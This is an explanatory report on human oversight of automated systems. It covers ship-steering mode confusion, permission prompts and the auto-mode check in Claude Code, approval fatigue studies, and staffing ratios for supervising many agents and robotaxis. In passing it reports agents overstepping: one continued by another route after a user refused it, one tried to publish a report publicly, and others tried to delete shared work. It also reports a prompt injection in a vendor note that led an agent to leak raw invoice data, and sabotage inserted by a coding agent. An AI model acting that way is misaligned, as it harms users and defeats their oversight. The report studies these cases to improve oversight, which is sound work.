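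| The next two minutes | Lee helm | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. The captain orders the ship to slow down, but only the left propeller slows, which turns the ship further left. |
| From 5:23 | Switches between the bridge and a station at the stern | The stern station takes control with its rudder setting already at 33 degrees left, and the rudder swings hard left. |
| Less than a minute before impact | Bridge | The crew turns the rudder right, too late. |

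Exactly one station controlled the steering at any moment, but the crew did not know which. Control of the rudder had passed to the lee helm. For about two minutes nobody steered, because the sailor there believed he controlled only the engines and the helmsman beside him was turning a wheel that no longer did anything.

The crew then moved control to the stern, which would have been the right response if the bridge equipment had failed, but here it only added more mode changes. The Diplomat's *US Navy Reports on Collisions in Pacific* (2017) records five transfers of steering in two minutes. Nobody pressed the large red button on the bridge that would have returned steering to the helm, because the crew thought it sent control to the stern.

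The crew made a second mode error with the engines. The ship's two throttles could work together or separately, and during the transfer the crew had separated them without realising it. A sailor pulled back one throttle to slow the ship, which would have been right if the throttles had been linked. The destroyer's original console had two physical levers joined by a metal pin, so a sailor could see and feel whether they moved together, but the Navy had replaced the levers with a screen.

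The steering system was also in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfer. In this mode, one station could take over the steering without the other's agreement.

Investigators and journalists differ on how much to blame the design. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, but also that the touch screens made the errors more likely. ProPublica built a 3D replica of the console for *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* and questioned whether any amount of training would have been enough. Its journalists found that it was easy to overlook which station controlled the steering, and that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and engine control in backup mode.

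The crew were also tired. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the sailor at the lee helm had come from a cruiser with a very different console. The captain had delayed calling up extra crew so that they could rest. One of them would have been an officer assigned to check that the ship carried out each steering and speed order. The screen was not the only cause, but even a rested crew would have needed a quick way to find out who had control.

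Similar errors happen on smaller vessels. In January 2013, a commuter ferry hit a pier in Manhattan, injuring 80 people. According to Professional Mariner, the captain did not know that the propulsion was in backup mode, and his usual way of transferring control between bridge stations on the approach left him too little time to react.

### Mode changes in current products

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on certain highways. According to the NTSB, if a driver presses the accelerator and exceeds that speed, the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. The driver has triggered the change, but probably only wanted to overtake. The instrument panel shows a different icon, and a driver who misses it gets a visual alert after 15 seconds without touching the wheel, during which a car at 80 mph travels a third of a mile.

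The driver is a monitor in both modes, so a driver who misses this change still has the right role but is less ready to act. A driver who thinks "hands-free" means that nobody has to watch makes a worse mistake, because they are a monitor who believes they are a fallback. That mistake may be avoidable. A study published by VDA, the German car industry association, found that hands-free systems caused no more mode confusion than hands-on ones when drivers learned about their role beforehand, though buyers may get much less explanation than study participants.

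Outside conditions can also change BlueCruise's mode. At roadworks, a closed or narrowed lane will usually end or restrict hands-free driving, but a lower speed limit alone will not. So a driver who assumes the system always hands back control at roadworks could be wrong.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The user doesn't have to approve every step and is mostly a fallback. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that if the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approvals. The system has then changed the user's role from fallback to approver.

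If the user is away and misses this change, the agent usually just waits, which is much safer than a car that nobody is steering. A user who is present could misread the permission requests. In auto mode, a request tends to follow a blocked action, so it deserves a careful look. After the switch, requests also cover routine actions, and a user who hasn't noticed the switch may puzzle over harmless commands or get into the habit of approving everything.

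Many users have also written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had rules broad enough to allow almost any code. Anthropic disables these broad rules in auto mode and restores them when the user switches to another mode. If the automatic return to manual approvals also restores them, some commands would run with neither the check nor a prompt, just after the check had found repeated problems. The user might believe that "manual" meant they were approving every command.

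Users will get little practice with this switch. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, so sessions with three in a row must be rarer.

Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, often hand over control when a site asks for a password or payment details. The site's request makes the user the operator partway through a task that the agent began. The user has to check that the page is genuine and the order is right, but may assume that the agent has already done so. Errors can also occur when the user hands control back. After paying, the user may wait for the agent to continue while the agent waits for the user to return control. Or the agent may resume from its earlier plan, in which the payment was still outstanding, and pay again.

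### What displays can fix

The obvious remedy is to show the mode clearly. In a driving simulator study, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, compared a basic visual display with one that signalled the automation's limits through several senses. The multisensory display improved mode awareness, but the effect depended on the situation. Mohammad and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, although studies consistently find that poor displays make confusion worse.

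*Adaptive automation* describes a simulator study in which the car took control while drivers were busy changing a CD. A status bar on the dashboard was of little use because they were looking at the CD. In the on-road study by Wilson and colleagues, even a sound did not stop drivers from missing an accidental switch-off.

People may also read the display correctly but misunderstand their job. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of mode confusion: misperceiving what the system is doing, not knowing how it works, and not seeing what this means for safety. An icon mainly addresses misperception. A message such as "Watch the road: the car may not stop" would address the other two causes better than the name of a mode, because it states the driver's duty. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be "Nothing runs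 until you approve it", if that is true.

### Fewer modes

A system with n modes has up to n(n − 1) possible transitions, so three modes allow up to 6 and six modes allow up to 30. Removing a mode therefore means people have several fewer transitions to learn. The experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues supports this.

Sarter and Woods also recommend fewer and simpler modes, but they acknowledge that customers want different things and that different conditions call for different methods. Pilots with less experience of automated cockpits already simplified their work by using one familiar mode nearly everywhere, even when another would have worked better. Mohammad and colleagues think strict limits on the number of modes are impractical for cars because regulations and manufacturers' designs vary so much.

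Reducing the number of roles may be more realistic. Five modes that all make the person a monitor are probably less dangerous than two that look alike but give the person different roles. Designers can also make transitions consistent. Kim and colleagues recommend that a car always return to the same mode after Level 3, whatever mode the driver was using before. Designers can also keep people out of rarely needed modes. For example, the NTSB recommended that the Navy's destroyers use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies.

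### Spoken transfer of control

Pilots who share a cockpit transfer control aloud. One says "You have control" and the other replies "I have control". In a common three-step version, the first pilot then repeats "You have control". The first pilot keeps flying until the other has accepted, so there should be no moment when each thinks the other is flying.

The practice seems to rest more on long use and sound reasoning than on controlled trials. The McCain collision also makes clear that a spoken exchange establishes only what two people intend, and the machine may be in a different state. If the sailor at the lee helm had announced "I have the engines" and the helmsman had answered "I have the steering", both would have described the captain's order correctly but been wrong about the ship. The exchange also needs a physical check, such as turning the wheel slightly and watching the rudder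 indicator.

Software can enforce the same exchange by refusing to transfer control until the receiving side accepts. The McCain had a similar safeguard, but its backup mode removed it, which shows that such a protection is useful only if it also covers the modes people use when things go wrong. Sarter and Woods considered requiring everyone's consent to every input but thought it would defeat automation's purpose of reducing people's work. Requiring consent only when a role changes would interrupt people much less.

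A browser agent could apply this at a payment page. It would state what it is handing over ("You are now in control of this page. I will do nothing until you return it"), wait for the user to accept, and check the page again before resuming to avoid paying twice. A user can still click "accept" without reading, just as a pilot can say the words out of habit.

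## When the user of an AI agent is also its overseer

A developer is writing payment code while an AI agent works in another window. The agent shows a command and waits for permission to run it. The developer has to stop thinking about payments, work out what the command would do and whether the task needs it, answer, and then find their place in the code again. The developer is an approver for those few seconds, then an operator again until the next request.

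Permission requests come often because agents work in small steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four such exchanges. In manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic says this leaves developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

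For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. Among the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop looking closely at new ones.

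### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well approvers catch dangerous requests. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

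Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
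| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed only the commands that auto mode let through, they would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, or about 5%, raising the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had been equally likely to catch any dangerous command, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

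Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so some of the drop may reflect their habits rather than fatigue.

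Fatigue also doesn't explain why the catch rate was so low at the start. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved 83% of the dangerous commands, so rest would at best return tired testers to catching about one in six.

### How much weight the result can bear

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully than a tester, whose wrong approval does no damage. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and a developer with a deadline may take less. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but the figure for developers at work could be quite different.

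Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in people letting it run for longer. It also reported no false-alarm rates for the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have caught 100%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

Even if developers caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would still catch only 54%. The automated check therefore seems better than a typical person clicking through prompts, at least at catching plainly dangerous commands. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted this conclusion on his blog in August 2026, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

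Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

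These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm overall. Users also chose their own mode. Some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The model that graded the sessions may have made mistakes.

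### What a permission prompt leaves out

An approver who reads every word of a prompt can still lack the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let every action run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

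*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see what is wrong unless they know how the agent made the file.

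Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests for approval each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24% when the prompt restated the user's original instructions, linked them to the agent's earlier steps and spelled out the consequence. With a plain chronological log of the same facts, they approved 33%, and the difference between the log and the organised version could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the information rather than from organising it.

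With the fullest prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the conventional one, and people approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, while reviewing five would take less than three minutes.

People in this experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers even with the conventional prompt. So did the participants in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. None of them worked in software. Some had to approve each of the agent's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

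| Experiment | What people were doing | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding work, with prompts along the way | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Only reviewing requests | One in two | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Only supervising the agent | Seven in 18 | 60% |

The requests differed too much for a direct comparison. Yan's "bad" requests included a $12 travel insurance policy, which a reasonable person might want. Still, the pattern fits research on baggage screening and on monitoring automation, where people missed more when targets were rare and when other work competed for their attention. Ordinary users of coding agents face both conditions, so the experiments in which reviewing was the only task probably overstate how many bad requests these users would catch.

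### Fewer and larger decisions

In everyday use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. It is hard to judge from that figure alone how careful they are, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect approver would approve 99%. By contrast, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts, so one decision covers many steps. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

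They may well do so, but the two kinds of request are not strictly comparable. According to *Permission modes* (2026), a page of Anthropic's documentation, a user who receives a plan can approve it in several ways or keep planning. Rejecting a plan is therefore often a request for changes, whereas refusing a command usually means that something is wrong with it. Bad plans may also be more common than bad commands. And nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans, so the 39% doesn't show how often people would catch one.

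A better reason to think that people review plans well is that they have an opinion to compare them with. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

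Asking less often could also keep people more alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which asks for approval of everything can be less safe than one which asks only about a few risky actions, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose people catch 5% of the dangerous commands they review when an agent asks about everything, and 17% when it asks rarely. Asking rarely will then catch more overall if the system flags more than about 29% of dangerous commands (0.05 / 0.17). That is not a demanding standard for a filter. But even with a perfect filter, people would still approve 83% of the dangerous commands, so the prompts themselves would also have to improve.

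Yan's experiment suggests that larger decisions are not necessarily better ones. Before the simulated day began, one group set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to review every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach.

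It isn't clear why, but people who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were also not perfectly comparable, since Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. At the least, the result shows that people may put off a general decision if the system lets them, and that receiving fewer prompts (11 instead of 18) did not make them stricter.

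An intermediate option is for the agent to ask the user to check its work at a few points during a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places these checkpoints where they should save the most time, weighing the time lost to interruptions against the time spent redoing work after an error. In their experiment, 39 of 48 participants preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study was about correcting mistakes efficiently, so it doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions more often with checkpoints.

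No early decision can cover everything, because some dangers arise only when the plan fails. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A user who had carefully approved "upload the report" would have had no chance to object to making it public.

Refusing a single command can be too narrow to work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. An approver needs a way to rule out an approach ("don't use my passwords for this") as well as a command.

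### An automated check in place of the approver

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a second AI model that judges the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, because users can review and undo the edits. Most other actions go to the model, which receives the user's messages and the action the agent is trying to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the model to approve an action it should block. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to proceed, usually without involving the user.

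This check does not tire, but its errors tend to concern what the user has agreed to. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate.

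The check is weakest at judging what the user meant, the one thing the user is best placed to judge. This is an argument for having the check screen routine commands and the user answer occasional questions about intent. That would help only if each question made the issue plain, as in "Did you mean to delete the branches your colleagues use too?", rather than showing the user one more command with an "allow" button.

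Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does examine every action. So by Anthropic's account, some users should remain approvers for some work, but they have to recognise when they have reached that work. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan. A user who doesn't know this may expect the agent to ask before doing anything serious, and so believe they are an approver when they are mostly a fallback.

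Many users had stopped acting as approvers before the default changed. In Anthropic's data from mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. For them, the automated check adds protection without removing any existing review.

### From approver to monitor

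People change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises data on this that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

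Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. In this report's terms, the user has moved from approver to monitor.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may come from users setting up the product as they liked it. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

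A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users catch more failures. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, the user already had enough help, or the user wanted to take the next step themselves. To judge whether these users are good monitors, Anthropic would need to know how many failures they let pass, which interruption counts don't measure.

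Longer turns are harder to monitor. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. A user who turns to other work during such a run has stopped monitoring, which leaves only the agent or an automated check to raise the alarm.

On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent knows it is unsure, but not when it makes a mistake with confidence, which is the kind of mistake a monitor is there to catch.

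### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is worse than tired people clicking "approve". Their claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and it has four steps:

1. The user of an agent is pursuing a goal of their own while also judging the agent's actions, and the agent produces more material than they can examine.
2. They cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code which passes its tests is correct.
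3. Because they do less of the thinking themselves, they lose the skill and the understanding of the work that they would need to spot a mistake.
4. Developers may then train agents on the approvals of these weakened overseers, which rewards output that is easy to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficulties.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers were careful with the code, but a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in it.

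The third step conflates two kinds of decline. One happens within a session, as in the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, and rest might reverse it. The other is a lasting loss of skill, and most of the evidence for it comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than oversaw it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who made sure they understood the AI's code scored far better afterwards than those who left the work to it. So skill may fade under nominal oversight but not under careful oversight. "Using agents degrades the overseer" would be a safer claim than the one Mitchell and colleagues make.

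The fourth step is a hypothesis about training. It would apply only if developers treated approvals as a sign of success without checking whether anyone had looked at what they approved, and Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether this happens. The warning is still reasonable. Salerno and colleagues make a similar point about permission systems that learn from past decisions. Repeated approval may come from fatigue or time pressure, and a system that treats it as a preference will ask for approval even less often.

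One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply, correctly, that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They also cite developers' accounts of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. This evidence is weak, since the essay study measured neither oversight nor lasting harm.

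The way people have adapted so far is better evidence for their reply. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risk evidently doesn't make people check more. The usage data are more encouraging. Experienced users step in more often, so some of the adaptation may be useful.

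A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem by showing people clearly what an agent is doing and why. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that following explanations takes the attention that long use wears down, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Better information did help in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where it more than halved unsafe approvals. But people still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests when they had nothing else to do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or its length. Better tools will probably help most when people have few decisions to make.

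The third objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary because AI systems will more reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on human preferences can't fix a problem caused by degraded human judgment. The legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works. Their first point is stronger, because Anthropic has recorded agents that, while trying to help, attempted to delete shared work or publish private files.

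Auto mode, which doesn't depend on the agent being well aligned, poses a harder challenge. If an automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 14%, the simplest response is to stop relying on the person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review, but for routine commands the evidence favours letting the check replace the person. Their argument then applies more strongly to the remaining cases, because the user sees only those the check can't settle, after long stretches with no decisions to make, and needs to understand the work well enough to judge them.

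## One person responsible for many AI systems

A developer whose agent no longer asks permission for every command has time to run others. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. Eight usually ran three coding sessions, typically to fill the time they would have spent waiting for a single agent. The extra agents can use up all of that time. One developer, who ran five or six sessions, reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

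### How many systems one person can help

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once:

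fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works well for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. While it runs, the developer has time to help nine others, so the fan-out is 27/3 + 1 = 10.

With ten agents, however, helping takes all of the developer's time. Nobody looks at an agent that hasn't asked for help, and there is no spare time to catch up if two ask at once. With seven agents, helping takes 42 minutes of every hour. The remaining 18 minutes allow about two and a half minutes for watching each agent.

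The formula therefore covers the work of a fallback or an approver but leaves out a monitor's checks. If the developer also spent three minutes checking each agent partway through its run, each agent would take up six of the developer's minutes in every 30, and the limit would fall from ten agents to five.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before the robot had detected any problem, for instance when it was heading quickly into a dead end. Users who distrusted a robot stepped in even sooner, so the measured neglect time depended partly on the user.

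An AI agent that stops less often to ask for help does not necessarily go longer without making a mistake. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions now that auto mode is the default. If that meant going from 3 minutes to 27, with one minute of help each time, fan-out calculated from these times would rise from 4 to 28. But longer runs can also leave more to review. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. That engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once, far fewer than 28.

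### Waiting for help

The fan-out formula assumes that each request arrives just as the person finishes with the last, but real requests bunch together. The table keeps the averages of 27 and 3 minutes and lets both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. One person helps the agents in the order they ask.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait before help begins |
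|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 29% | 1.1 minutes |
| 7 | 64% | 56% | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 78% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 97% | 15.9 minutes |

The average wait more than doubles when the number of agents rises from seven to ten. Even with ten agents, the person is idle 17% of the time, because agents that are waiting for help don't generate new requests. A manager who saw this idle time might assign five more agents, which would raise the average wait to 16 minutes.

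The time the person needs to take over adds to these waits. The delay matters most when the stopped system is in the way, such as a car stopped in a traffic lane.

### The cost of switching

People also need time to remember what each system was doing. If that adds two minutes to every intervention, interaction time rises from 3 minutes to 5 and fan-out drops from 10 to 6.4. The developer had 30% of the time free with seven agents, but those agents would now need 35 minutes of help in every 32 minutes.

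Two minutes may be optimistic, since programmers returning to their own interrupted code rarely start editing it within a minute. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed lost track of which session was working on which feature, and missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer. Olsen and Goodrich expect each robot to take more effort to manage as people add robots, because they have more to hold in memory. *Fan-Out Revisited*, by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), presents a new model and reports that it is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

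Experiments with robots support the idea that a robot's autonomy frees its operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe one in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. They got through many more problems when the robot handled more of the driving, although very few people took part. But participants used their spare attention for arithmetic, which is easier than keeping track of a second robot.

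In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich measured how long robots could go without attention and how efficiently people could direct them. They used those measurements to predict a team's performance, then compared the prediction with how the team performed when a user guided three robots through an exploration task. A company could use the same method to test its limits on how many AI agents one person oversees.

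Sometimes the task limits how many systems are useful before the person's attention does. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a third robot doesn't help in a search for two targets, and that robots starting in the same corner get in each other's way. Coding agents that edit the same files have a similar problem, so developers try to keep the agents' work separate.

### Studies of people supervising several agents

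Long and colleagues built a tool to make supervising several AI agents easier. It plans tasks around their dependencies, keeps a log for each agent and shows on one dashboard which agents are waiting for input. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at their peak and said keeping track took less effort. But they did not report feeling significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong.

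The tool's designers ran this small study of short tasks. The split in the results is still plausible, because a dashboard can show that an agent has finished without making its work easier to judge. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an adult reads about 5. Three agents writing continuously would produce at least 19 times as much text as their supervisor could read.

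In one experiment, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when an automated monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. A tool that only helps people keep up with more agents could therefore lead them to accept more bad work.

Some evidence suggests that overseeing many AI systems is tiring. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this mental fatigue. Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. According to Fortune (2026), a high level of AI oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Big Medium's *When using AI leads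 to brain fry* quotes the researchers' description of the symptoms, which include a "buzzing" feeling, slower decisions and headaches.

These findings are associations in self-reported data. Julie Bedard of Boston Consulting Group told Axios that the researchers had seen the problem in people regarded as high performers, who may already have had more demanding jobs. Some respondents said they were making more small mistakes, but a survey cannot measure how many failures they missed.

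### How robotaxi companies staff remote assistance

Robotaxi companies already rely on a few people to help many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice not control* reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though some are parked or charging. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty.

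Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. The article takes Waymo's much higher ratio of vehicles to assistants as evidence that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably true on an ordinary day, but if the Chinese operators had to watch their vehicles, part of the gap may exist because they were doing a different job. Waymo's assistants are approvers because they only answer requests, and they return to a shared pool after each one.

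In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven US companies for details of their remote assistance. Aurora (2026) replied that if nobody answers one of its driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that it plans staffing from expected trips and from request rates by city and time of day. It withheld those rates and its staffing ratios as confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how busy the assistants are. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle requests help. Its letter does not make clear whether anyone at Zoox has to notice trouble without a request.

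A shared pool is very efficient when requests are independent. If each request takes an average of one minute and a lone assistant is busy 60% of the time, requests wait 90 seconds on average. If ten assistants share ten times as many requests, each is still busy 60% of the time, but the average wait drops to 1.5 seconds because all ten are rarely busy at once.

As Koopman notes, no single person in a pool has to be qualified for every role, provided that someone sends each request to the right person. Waymo's assistants take only the kinds of request they are certified for, and a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. This puts experienced people on the hardest cases, but it divides the pool into smaller ones, which are easier to overwhelm.

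### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

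The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic signals start to go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems at them in the first hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the electrical substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
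| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual level, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
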